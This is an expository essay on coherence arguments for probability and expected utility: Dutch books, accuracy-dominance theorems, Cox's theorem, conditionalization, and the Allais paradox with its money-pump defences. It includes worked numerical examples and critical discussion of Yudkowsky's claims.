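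Yudkowsky regards the bets as shorthand for a longer story that assumes only that people prefer more apples to fewer. In it, Ben can trade an apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. By his credences, this is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he accepts and gets 0.8 apples for his one either way. If his credences had instead added up to 0.9, he would have valued a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 and refused to trade one apple for them. Each case involves a single trade and no money, so the bus fare doesn't matter. But the story also assumes that Ben values a gamble by multiplying the value of each result by his credence in it and adding up the products. This rule is much of what the argument for expected utility was meant to establish, and Yudkowsky relies on other theorems for it.

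### Bets as a picture of inconsistency

Ben would surely refuse the trade if someone described it as "0.8 apples for one apple". Many philosophers think the real complaint against him is that his choice depends on how the trade is described, and that the bookmaker only dramatizes this. Brian Skyrms found this view in Ramsey, who wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". A heads ticket and a tails ticket together pay a dollar however the coin lands, yet Ben values the two tickets at $1.30 and the dollar at $1.

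On this reading, it doesn't matter whether he bets, or whether the bets he is offered would guarantee him a gain (a "Czech book") instead of a loss. But the reading doesn't fit every violation. Someone who is not quite certain of Fermat's Last Theorem breaks the rules, since a proven theorem should get a credence of 1, but she need not have given the same thing two different values. The reading also assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. The encyclopedia concludes that a Dutch book reveals a defect in how a person evaluates options, provided that certain idealised assumptions link her credences to her evaluations. A further argument would have to show that rationality requires that link.

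Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, agrees that the Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency, but considers this a weakness because he wants an argument for probability that appeals only to the results of decisions. Imaginary bets lead only to imaginary losses, so he sees no reason why consistency with a thought experiment should constrain people's real decisions. He also says that belief "is not literally the same thing as willingness to bet". He still finds hypothetical bets useful for persuading people to think in probabilities, but he would rest the theory on Wald's theorem, which deals with the agent's own decision problem.

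His complaint does not change the fact that anyone who trades at incoherent prices, for whatever reason, follows a dominated strategy. But the bets do not show that having incoherent credences commits anyone to trading at those prices.

### Accuracy instead of money

Another kind of argument relies on how close a person's credences are to the truth, rather than on bets. The ideal credence in heads is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its ideal value, so a lower score is better.

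| Credences | Penalty if heads | Penalty if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 0.6, tails 0.7 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| Heads 0.45, tails 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

Credences of 0.45 and 0.55 are more accurate than Ben's in both states, even if he never bets on anything. This matters to him as long as he cares about accuracy.

In the earlier picture, the better credences are the point on the line of probabilistic credences nearest to Ben's. His point is (0.6, 0.7), the nearest is (0.45, 0.55), and the path between them meets the line at a right angle. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the point for the true state, so by Pythagoras's theorem Ben's penalty is higher in either state by the squared length of this path, which is 0.045. With more events, the angle may be wider than a right angle, which makes the improvement larger. De Finetti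 proved the general result for squared error in 1974.

The result would mean little if it depended on squaring the errors, and it does fail if we use the absolute difference instead. Ben's penalties are then 1.1 if heads and 0.9 if tails. They add up to 2, as do the penalties for every other pair of credences in heads and tails. Any change that lowers the penalty in one state raises it by the same amount in the other, so no pair of credences, including Ben's, is dominated.

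A standard objection to the plain difference is that it gives forecasters a reason to misreport their credences. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecaster whose credence in an event is 0.6. Under squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she announces 0.6 and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65, so she does best to be honest. Under the plain difference, she expects a penalty of 0.48 if she announces 0.6, 0.47 if she announces 0.65, and 0.40 if she announces complete certainty. A scoring rule is *proper* (many authors say "strictly proper") if announcing her actual credence, and nothing else, always minimises a person's expected penalty.

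In 2009, Predd and colleagues published a theorem that covers every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning one where small changes in a credence never make the penalty jump. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual credences. If the credences are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total in every state. If they are coherent, every other set has a higher total in at least one state. The proof associates each scoring rule with its own notion of distance, called a Bregman divergence, and moves the incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, as in the picture above. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Ben's total penalties are then about 1.715 if heads and 1.273 if tails, and credences of 0.45 and 0.55 reduce them to 1.597 and 1.196.

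Later work has weakened the theorem's conditions. In 2022, Richard Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen each proved versions in which the total need not be a sum. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker condition would be enough. The accuracy argument and the betting argument also rule out the same credences for a large class of strictly proper rules. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, proved that under these rules a person escapes this kind of dominance exactly when no bookmaker can make a book against her.

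### Which measures of accuracy count

The argument now depends on why a measure of accuracy should be proper. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce became the first to use dominance in accuracy to defend the rules of probability. He listed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet and proved that, under every such measure, coherent credences dominate incoherent ones. In 2009 he argued for propriety directly. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) explains that, on his argument, any set of probabilistic credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. Under an improper measure, someone with those credences would expect another set to be at least as accurate, so she could rationally abandon them. Hájek criticises this argument and Pettigrew defends it. Joyce's argument favours the side it is meant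 to support, because it protects every probabilistic set of credences in this way but does not protect Ben's.

Ben Levinstein defends proper measures on practical grounds. If we value a credence by how well its owner does in the decisions it leads to, averaged over many decisions, the resulting measures are proper. But this defence brings practical choices back into an argument that was supposed to do without them. Levinstein also found a difficulty for proper measures. How much someone cares about the accuracy of a belief may depend on how things turn out. For example, he may care much more about the accuracy of his beliefs about a person's well-being if he meets that person and falls in love with them. If the weights on accuracy depend on the state like this, the measure is no longer proper and the dominance argument fails.

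Which credences count as an improvement depends on which proper measure is used. The probabilistic credences in heads that dominate Ben's lie between about 0.430 and 0.474 by the Brier score, and between about 0.424 and 0.471 by the logarithmic rule. These ranges overlap, so Ben can choose a credence that is an improvement by both measures. But the theorem does not guarantee an overlap for every case and every family of measures. Without one, a person might reasonably keep their current credences, since each improvement would be a risk by some other legitimate measure.

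Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that improving accuracy may conflict with the evidence. In their trick coin example, with the sides swapped to fit Ben, he knows that the coin has a 0.7 chance of landing tails, and his credence in tails is 0.7. Every set of credences that dominates his by the Brier score has a different credence in tails, because if tails stays at 0.7, any change to his credence in heads makes his score worse in one of the two states. However, the objection depends on the claim that Ben's evidence supports his credences. If he knows that the coin must land heads or tails, a 0.7 chance of tails is also evidence for a 0.3 chance of heads.

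Dominance is a bad guide when the choice affects the state, as with the smoker who listed the states by how long she would live. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether some claim is true. If Ben has a credence of 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its denial, she makes it true, and his Brier penalty is 0.05. If he has any other credences, she makes the claim false when his credence in it is above one half, and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are more accurate than 0.8 and 0.1 whether the claim is true or false. But if Ben adopts them, she will make the claim false, and his penalty will be 1.445. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument for probability doesn't apply in such cases, while Michael Caie would abandon the argument.

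The comparison must also use the same list of events for every set of credences. Someone with credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails has a Brier penalty of 0.5, and could halve it however the coin lands by having no opinion about tails. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem, because she could then lower her average penalty by having opinions only about certainties.

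Attitudes to risk cause a problem when a score is an actual payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that only two kinds of payment rule give people no reason to lie, however risk-averse they are. One pays the same whatever the person reports. Under the other, all that matters about the report is whether it is above or below one half. Both kinds allow some freedom in what they pay for reports of exactly 0 or 1. So no single rule gives everyone a reason to report their exact credence. The accuracy argument is less exposed to this problem, because Ben prefers 0.605 to 0.65 and 0.405 to 0.45 however much he fears a large penalty. But anyone who defends a proper measure because it rewards honesty assumes that people care only about the *expected* penalty.

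### Cox's theorem

Lists of coherence theorems often include a result that Richard Cox published in 1946. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay critical of it, takes a statement of its assumptions from the philosopher Mark Colyvan:

- A degree of belief is a real number.
- A person's belief in "not P" depends only on her belief in P.
- Her belief in "P and Q" depends only on her belief in P given Q and her belief in Q.

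Given these assumptions and some technical ones, her degrees of belief are probabilities, possibly on a different scale. The theorem contains no dominance claim, because it doesn't compare how well she would do with how well someone with other beliefs would do.

Ben's credences may be compatible with Cox's theorem. Raising 0.6 and 0.7 to the power of about 1.616 gives 0.438 and 0.562, which add up to 1. If the same conversion turns the rest of his credences into probabilities, then under Cox's theorem he is reporting probabilities on an unusual scale. The bookmaker still takes 30 cents from him if he uses the unconverted numbers as prices.

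*The Credence Assumption* rejects the first of Cox's assumptions. Nothing obliges anyone to attach a number to every belief, and doing so implies that any two claims can be compared in likelihood, which many people doubt. The essay holds that Dutch books and accuracy arguments no longer apply without this assumption. A person without credences can't have incoherent ones, but she can still lose 30 cents by paying $1.30 for the two tickets.

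## Updating by a rule other than Bayes's

Ben's credences were inconsistent at a single moment, but a person can also have consistent credences today and plan to change them badly tomorrow. Suppose Nora thinks her well is equally likely to be contaminated or clean, and she is about to test the water. The test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the well is contaminated and 0.2 if it is clean, so she gives a probability of 0.4 to "positive and contaminated" and 0.1 to "positive and clean". By Bayes's theorem, the probability of contamination is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, given a positive result and 0.2 given a negative one.

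*Conditionalization* is the rule that a person's new credence in a hypothesis should be her old credence in it given what she has just learned. Nora plans to follow this rule if the result is negative. If it is positive, she plans to move her credence only to 0.6, because she doesn't like to be swayed by a single test. Her credences today obey the rules of probability, and so would credences of 0.6 and 0.4 tomorrow. The arguments against her are about her *plan*, which she makes before seeing the result and which covers both possible results.

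### A book in two stages

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against plans like Nora's, and Paul Teller published it. The bookmaker knows her plan, but knows no more about the water than she does. He offers her three trades:

1. Before the test, she pays $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if the well is contaminated. He refunds the price if the result is negative.
2. Also before the test, she pays $0.10 for a ticket that pays $0.20 if the result is positive.
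3. After a positive result, she sells him a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the well is contaminated.

Each trade is fair by the credences she has when she makes it.

| Nora's gain in dollars | Negative | Positive, contaminated | Positive, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket | 0 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Ticket on a positive result | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Later sale | 0 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

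After a positive result, she sells for 60 cents what she bought for 80, losing 20 cents whatever is in the well. The second trade spreads that loss over both results. In general, the sure loss is the probability of the evidence times the gap between the planned credence and the one Bayes's theorem gives. If the planned credence is too high, the bookmaker reverses the first and third trades. In Talbott's example (*Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, 2008), the evidence has a probability of 0.2 and the gap is 0.1, so the agent loses 2 cents in every case.

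The theorem covers any finite list of possible results of which exactly one will occur. If a person's plan departs from conditionalization for any result to which she gives a positive probability, some set of bets, each acceptable when she makes it, together lose money in every state. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987 by showing that no such set of bets exists against a person whose credences obey the rules of probability and who conditionalizes. Suppose Nora planned to move to 0.8. Buying a ticket for 80 cents after a positive result would then be equivalent to buying a conditional ticket for 80 cents today. A bookmaker could therefore guarantee her a loss with bets made at two times only if he could do so with bets made today, and no set of bets made at one time guarantees a loss for someone with coherent prices.

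Nora can still be led into a sure loss even if she foresees the original one and refuses the first trade, as the pizza eater did when she knew all the offers in advance. The argument is of the kind Skyrms gave for agents who look ahead. Suppose the bookmaker announces only that he will offer 60 cents for a ticket on contamination if the result is positive. Nora knows that she will accept. By her present credences the ticket will then be worth 80 cents, so she expects to lose 20 cents with probability one half, and she would pay 5 cents today to have the offer withdrawn. She then loses 5 cents in every state, although she could have kept her money by refusing both deals. Someone who planned to move to 0.8 would refuse the later offer anyway, and so would pay nothing to have it withdrawn.

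One difficulty for Ben's book was that a person might accept each bet alone but not the whole package. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says this objection doesn't seem to arise for conditionalization, and credits the point to Skyrms.

### What Nora expects to lose

There is also an argument against Nora's plan that doesn't involve a bookmaker. Suppose she can buy a filter after she sees the result. Buying it lowers her utility by 7 units, and the filter saves her 10 if the well is contaminated. With a credence of 0.6 she would not buy it, because she would expect it to save her only 6. By her present credences, though, buying it after a positive result would gain her 8 − 7 = 1 unit on average. She can already see that her plan will probably lead her to the wrong decision. Peter Brown proved in 1976 that, whatever decision a person will face after the evidence comes in, she expects conditionalizing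 to serve her at least as well as any other plan, and that for every other plan there is some decision in which she expects that plan to do worse than conditionalizing.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace utility with accuracy. Their argument assumes that a person's present credences obey the rules of probability, that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, and that she should choose the plan with the best expected accuracy by those credences. Under these assumptions, every conditionalizing plan has better expected accuracy than every plan that doesn't conditionalize. If Nora's credence in contamination is scored by squared error, her expected penalty after a positive result is 0.16 when she moves to 0.8 and 0.20 when she moves to 0.6.

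This is only an expected loss. If the result is positive and the well is clean, a credence of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.36, while 0.8 has a penalty of 0.64. Nora's plan does better when the test misleads her, so the Bayesian plan does not dominate it. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, compare such a bad bet to a lottery ticket, which may be foolish to buy but is not inconsistent, since the buyer might win. They add that many decision theorists reject maximising expected value, even if they accept dominance. An argument that assumes expected utility is of limited use to anyone trying to establish it.

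Greaves and Wallace's theorem bears directly on a claim in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, where Yudkowsky asserts that no other method of updating, whether or not Bayes inspired it, can earn a higher expected score. He is right if the score is proper, but not if it is the absolute difference between credence and truth, because Nora would then expect to do better by moving to complete certainty. The claim also covers only the score that she herself expects. If the test is worse than she believes, and only 60 per cent of the wells that test positive are contaminated, her average penalty will be 0.24 if she moves to 0.6 and 0.28 if she moves to 0.8. Yudkowsky's law ranks updates by the probabilities a person starts with, so a person with a bad prior may follow it and still score worse than someone who doesn't.

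### A loss of accuracy in every state

Pettigrew and Briggs get from an expected loss to a sure one by scoring the prior and the plan together. The total penalty is the penalty for today's credences plus the penalty for whatever credences the plan leads to tomorrow. They allow the two penalties to have different weights, for people who care less about their future accuracy.

Nora's credence today is 0.4 in "positive and contaminated" and 0.1 in "positive and clean", and her credence in contamination tomorrow will be 0.6 if the result is positive. We can compare these three credences with 0.37, 0.17 and 0.685, where the third is what Bayes's theorem gives for the first two, since 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.17) is about 0.685. We can leave out her credence after a negative result because it can be 0.2 in both cases.

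| Total squared error | Negative | Positive, contaminated | Positive, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora: 0.40, 0.10, then 0.60 | 0.170 | 0.530 | 1.330 |
| Alternative: 0.37, 0.17, then 0.685 | 0.166 | 0.525 | 1.295 |

The alternative is more accurate than Nora's credences in every state, including the earlier exception, where the test misleads her. Its later credence is still worse than hers in that state, but its higher prior for "positive and clean" more than makes up the difference.

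Pettigrew and Briggs proved that if a plan does not conditionalize on a prior, some coherent, conditionalizing pair of prior and plan is more accurate than that pair in every state. The accuracy measure must be continuous and strictly proper, and must add up the penalties for separate credences. They also claimed that no other pair even weakly dominates a coherent, conditionalizing one, but Nielsen (2021) gave a counterexample in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*.

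Nielsen's example relies on evidence to which the prior gives a probability of zero. Conditionalization doesn't constrain the response to such evidence, because the formula would require dividing by zero. In the example there are three possible worlds, and the agent is initially certain that the first is not the actual one. If she learns that it *is* the actual one, she plans to become certain of the second. Her plan counts as conditionalizing, but its Brier penalty in the first world is 4. A plan that accepts the evidence would have a penalty of zero there and the same penalties as hers elsewhere. Nielsen repairs the theorem by also requiring that a plan make the agent certain of whatever she learns, and proves that no pair of prior and plan that meets this further condition is dominated. A person who gives every possible result a positive probability meets the condition automatically when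 she conditionalizes.

Both accuracy arguments also depend on how much accuracy matters. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good. If something else matters too, Nora might have good reason to adopt a slightly less accurate plan. The theorem would still be true, but it would not be enough to determine which plan she should adopt.

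### From the plan to the update

The table shows that Nora should not combine her prior with her plan, but it doesn't show which of them should change. She could keep her prior and plan to move to 0.8. Or she could keep her plan to move to 0.6 and adopt a prior that supports it, such as 0.3 for "positive and contaminated" and 0.2 for "positive and clean". No other pair of prior and plan is more accurate than either of these combinations in every state.

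It is harder still to show that Nora must move to 0.8 once she has seen a positive result. Pettigrew and Briggs give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes his mind, and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. Together, the two actions are dominated, because he would have more money if he had never bought the tickets. But it doesn't follow that he should have kept them once he no longer wanted to go. They conclude that Nora's credences before and after the result should fit together, but that this doesn't oblige her to move to 0.8 just because 0.8 follows from her old prior.

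A sceptic may ask why a person's credences at different times should fit together if they are consistent on each day. Pettigrew and Briggs answer that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime, but they admit that a sceptic can insist that only accuracy at a given time matters. That position is easy to hold under proper measures of accuracy, because once Nora's new credence is 0.6, she expects a move to 0.8 to make her less accurate.

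A defender of conditionalization could say that rational people make plans and carry them out. According to Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, this defense requires that Nora know in advance which results are possible, that rationality require her to plan for each of them, and that it require her to stick to the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these claims. Bas van Fraassen denies that anyone has to make such a plan, and Pettigrew himself has denied that one has to follow it. Lewis's Dutch book requires a plan, or at least a settled disposition, because the bookmaker has to decide *before* the test whether to sell Nora the conditional ticket or buy it from her.

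Pettigrew also found a gap in the argument about plans. The standard theorems assume that a plan allows exactly one response to each result. Suppose instead that Nora's plan allows her to move to either 0.6 or 0.9 after a positive result. If the bookmaker sells her the conditional ticket for 80 cents and she moves to 0.9, he will have to pay 90 cents to buy it back. If he instead buys it from her for 80 cents and she moves to 0.6, she will pay only 60 cents to get it back. No series of bets guarantees her a loss, even though her plan rules out the credence that Bayes's theorem gives.

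The reason is that Nora's prior is a weighted average of the credences her plan allows. She could be treating her later choice of credence as further evidence about the well, and conditionalizing on both that choice and the test result. Pettigrew shows that almost any single update can belong to a plan of this kind, as long as the person becomes certain of what she learned. So if we see Nora move from 0.5 to 0.6 without knowing her plan, the Dutch book argument gives us no reason to call the move irrational.

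The accuracy arguments can rule out the looser plan if we score it by the average penalty of its permitted responses. With equal weights, Nora's expected penalty after a positive result is 0.185, worse than 0.16. But we could describe the states more finely, so that each also specifies which credence she will adopt. If she thinks she is more likely to adopt 0.9 when the well is contaminated, the looser plan can have the best expected accuracy by her own estimate. Pettigrew considers the averaging method reasonable, but sees no argument that rules out the finer description.

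### When evidence is less tidy

In all of these theorems, the possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one will be true. The person also has a credence in each beforehand and becomes certain of the one she learns. Some philosophers think learning is always like this. Others disagree, but Pettigrew expects them to accept that it sometimes is, as when someone steps on digital scales or asks an expert a yes-or-no question.

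Suppose the laboratory calls Nora if the result is positive and not otherwise, and she is too busy to notice when no call comes. She will either learn that the result is positive or learn nothing. These don't form a partition, because learning nothing doesn't rule out a positive result. If she conditionalizes on what she learns, she moves to 0.8 after a call and otherwise stays at 0.5. By her prior, she would be more accurate on average if she were disposed to drop to 0.2 whenever no call came, since her expected penalty in those cases would be 0.16 instead of 0.25. Yudkowsky's claim about expected scores therefore fails here if "the Bayesian update" means conditionalizing on what one has learned. The claim holds if the phrase means conditionalizing on the fact that no call came, but Nora hasn't noticed that fact. Nielsen accepts that evidence need not form a partition, and expects that his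 theorems will need generalising to cover such cases.

A person can also become certain of something false. Suppose the result is negative and Nora misreads it as positive. The bookmaker refunds the 80 cents, her second ticket pays nothing, and she sells him a ticket on contamination for 60 cents. If the well is clean, she finishes 50 cents ahead, so he no longer has a sure gain. Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments assume people never become certain of something false, and he gave a Dutch book argument that does not need this assumption. Pettigrew (2020) derived Rescorla's argument from a more general one and extended the accuracy-dominance argument in the same way.

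In poor light, Nora might not become certain of either result. If she ends up 90 per cent confident that the result is positive, then under Richard Jeffrey's rule she averages the two conditional probabilities, weighting each by her confidence in that result: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Brad Armendt and Skyrms extended the Dutch book to people who break Jeffrey's rule. But Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, argue that the rule conflicts with the aim of minimising inaccuracy. The betting and accuracy arguments both support Nora's original plan, but they may support different responses to an unclear result.

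Finally, Nora might conditionalize perfectly and then forget the result, so that her credence goes back to 0.5. After a positive result, the bookmaker sells her a ticket on contamination for 80 cents and buys it back for 50 once she has forgotten. After a negative result, he buys a ticket from her for 20 cents and later sells it back for 50. She loses 30 cents in every state. But the bookmaker must remember the result to know whether to buy or sell. If his later offer had to be the same whatever the result, every trade she accepted would be at least fair on average by her original credences, so she could not lose in every state. The loss comes from his better memory, and it is doubtful that it counts against how she responds to evidence. She could avoid this Dutch book by ignoring the test and staying at 0.5, but that would expose her to Lewis's Dutch book.

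## The Allais preferences and the independence axiom

An agent can rank her options without cycles, obey the rules of probability and update by Bayes's theorem, and still not maximise expected utility, because those requirements don't determine how she values a gamble from its prizes and their chances. The independence axiom provides much of the missing constraint. It requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change her preference between them. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published pairs of choices in which many people seem to break the axiom. Yudkowsky uses an adapted version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where each gamble pays either its prize or nothing.

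| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | 100% |
| 1B | $5 million | 90% |
| 2A | $1 million | 50% |
| 2B | $5 million | 45% |

Suppose Mira prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, as Yudkowsky reports most people do. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she maximises expected utility, both of these must be true:

- 1A over 1B: u(1) > 0.9 u(5) + 0.1 u(0)
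- 2B over 2A: 0.45 u(5) + 0.55 u(0) > 0.5 u(1) + 0.5 u(0)

Subtracting 0.5 u(0) from both sides of the second line and doubling gives 0.9 u(5) + 0.1 u(0) > u(1), which contradicts the first. So no utilities fit her choices, however little she cares about the extra $4 million. Someone who maximises expected utility should choose 1B and 2B if the extra $4 million would add more than one ninth as much utility as the first million, and 1A and 2A if it would add less.

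The choice between 2A and 2B is the choice between 1A and 1B with a coin flip added before the gamble. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails she plays the gamble she chose. Under the independence axiom, the coin flip should not change which gamble she prefers.

### What people choose in experiments

Allais's best-known gambles have a different structure. A lottery with a hundred tickets shows it most clearly (prizes in millions of francs):

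| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People who violate the axiom typically choose A over B and D over C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage admitted that he at first preferred A and D. After he laid the gambles out as tickets, he switched from D to C and said he had corrected an error.

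Economists call this the common-consequence effect. Yudkowsky's gambles scale both chances down by the same factor, so they test the common-ratio effect, which also goes back to Allais. Evidence about one effect may not apply to the other.

Most of the early experiments used very large hypothetical prizes. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments on the common-consequence version and concluded that the effect is fragile. Their data include experiments by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), who used a representative sample of the Dutch population, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016).

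| Experiment | People | Fits expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, huge imaginary prizes | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, same prizes, shown in stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, huge imaginary prizes | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, small real prizes | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
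| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

People who chose at random would fit expected utility half the time, so the 49.6% in the first row is not evidence for the theory. But random choice would also produce the two kinds of violation equally often, and in that row one is six times as common as the other. The last row shows the reverse of the usual pattern. Allais's risky option moves ten tickets to the top prize for every one it moves to nothing, while Baillon and colleagues split the probability almost evenly between the two. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that reversals are more common with even splits.

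They also estimate that people are about 13.5 percentage points more likely to choose A and D when they see plain lists of probabilities than when they see the gambles in stages or as frequencies. Imaginary prizes add about 10 points, but that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 6 points after allowing for similarities between experiments from the same article.

Choice experiments on the common-ratio version can show an apparent Allais effect even if nobody has Allais preferences. Halving both chances also halves the difference in expected utility between the options, so people are more likely to pick the wrong one by mistake. If most people prefer 1A, more of them will choose wrongly in the second choice than in the first, which looks like an Allais effect. In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people to put values on gambles instead of choosing between them, and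 found no systematic preference of this kind. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares the two kinds of test.

Whether Mira's preferences are irrational doesn't depend on how many people share them. But people who choose A and D from a printed list may not do so when they can see the coin, as in Conlisk's second row. This matters for the next argument, which also presents the gambles in stages.

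### A switch and two pennies

Yudkowsky uses a switch to turn Mira's preferences into a loss. The switch can point to A or B, and it starts at A. In one minute, somebody will flip a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

Before the flip, she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B. She prefers 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now she is choosing between 1A and 1B. She prefers 1A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

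To check for dominance, we have to compare the strategies in every state, including those where the coin lands heads. Below, "good draw" means the 90%-probability event in which 1B would pay.

| Strategy | Heads | Tails, good draw | Tails, bad draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Move it to B, then back on tails | −$0.01 | $999,999.98 | $999,999.98 |
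| Move it to B and leave it there | −$0.01 | $4,999,999.99 | −$0.01 |

Leaving the switch alone is a penny better than Mira's strategy on heads and two cents better on tails, so her strategy is strictly dominated. The strategy in the last row, which she liked best when she paid the first penny, isn't dominated, since it does far better if she gets the good draw.

The example works only if both choices occur in one sequence. If Mira takes 1A this year and 2B next year, in two unrelated lotteries, neither choice is dominated, though she still violates the axiom. Yudkowsky nevertheless asserts that failing to be viewable as an expected utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". The example doesn't establish this even for agents who face both choices in sequence, because it assumes that Mira pays the first penny without thinking about the second.

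### If Mira looks ahead

If she works backwards from the last choice, she predicts that on tails she will move the switch back, so paying the first penny would gain her nothing. She therefore leaves the switch at A and loses no money, but this leaves her with 2A when she would have preferred 2B.

Mira still loses a penny under a different offer. The switch now starts at B, and on tails she can move it to A for free. Before the flip, someone offers to lock it at B for a penny. Mira knows that if she declines, she will move the switch on tails and get 2A. She prefers 2B, even minus a penny, so she pays. But if she had declined the lock and then left the switch alone, she would still have had 2B and been a penny better off in every state.

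Gustafsson's argument for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on an offer of this kind. The argument rules out a reversal, in which someone prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture containing Y to the mixture containing X. Expected utility theory needs a stronger axiom, which also rules out preferring X to Y but being indifferent once both are mixed with something else. Gustafsson extends the argument to cover this case, but has to add assumptions, including transitivity.

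This offer also led to a correction in a recent debate. In his LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argued that rationality doesn't require independence, and that agents who predict their own choices can violate it without being money-pumped. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that such agents sometimes settle for a dominated plan, which counts as being pumped on the usual definition. Kendiukhov accepted this and added a note to the post. He now bases his argument on agents who stick to a plan.

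### Keeping to the plan

If Mira moves the switch to B and leaves it there whatever the coin does, no offer described so far can exploit her. The objection to this defence comes from a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. He imposed two conditions on choices in a decision tree:

- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent carries out the plan she made at the start.
- **Consequentialism.** At each point, her choice depends only on what can still happen. (The word has a different meaning in ethics.)

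Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply independence. Suppose Mira prefers 1A to 1B. After tails, she chooses between a sure million (1A) and a 90% chance of five million (1B). By consequentialism, she must choose as she would if there had been no coin, so she takes 1A. By dynamic consistency, she must have planned to take 1A on tails. Choosing that plan means choosing 2A over 2B, as long as she judges a two-stage gamble by its overall probabilities. So she can't prefer both 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A.

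Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply independence, but an agent who gives up consequentialism can keep dynamic consistency and violate independence. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that people who violate independence should do this. Consequentialism requires an agent to ignore the branches that did not happen and evaluate the rest of the tree as if it were new. Machina thought this begged the question, because for an agent who violates independence, the value of one branch can depend on the others, so a risk she has already run can still matter to her.

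In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but would rather flip a coin than do either. These preferences violate independence. She flips the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a coin flip to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another flip. She can reasonably refuse because he has already had his chance. If only what could still happen mattered, he would be right, and she would have to keep flipping for as long as Abigail kept winning.

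The example is persuasive, but it may not show that independence is wrong. The mother values fairness, and "Abigail gets the treat after a fair draw" seems to be a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If we count these as different outcomes, her preferences obey the axiom. The same defense doesn't work for Mira, because nobody is treated unfairly when she keeps the switch at B.

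McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is a book-length defence of resolute choice. On both McClennen's and Machina's accounts, Mira's strategy is the last row of the table, which no other strategy dominates. The drawback is that two people with the same tastes could face the same choice between a sure million and a 90% chance of five million, and be right to choose differently because one of them reached it through a coin toss. It is also unclear when the plan begins. Mira has faced many risks in her life, and someone who counts past risks has to say which of them still matter.

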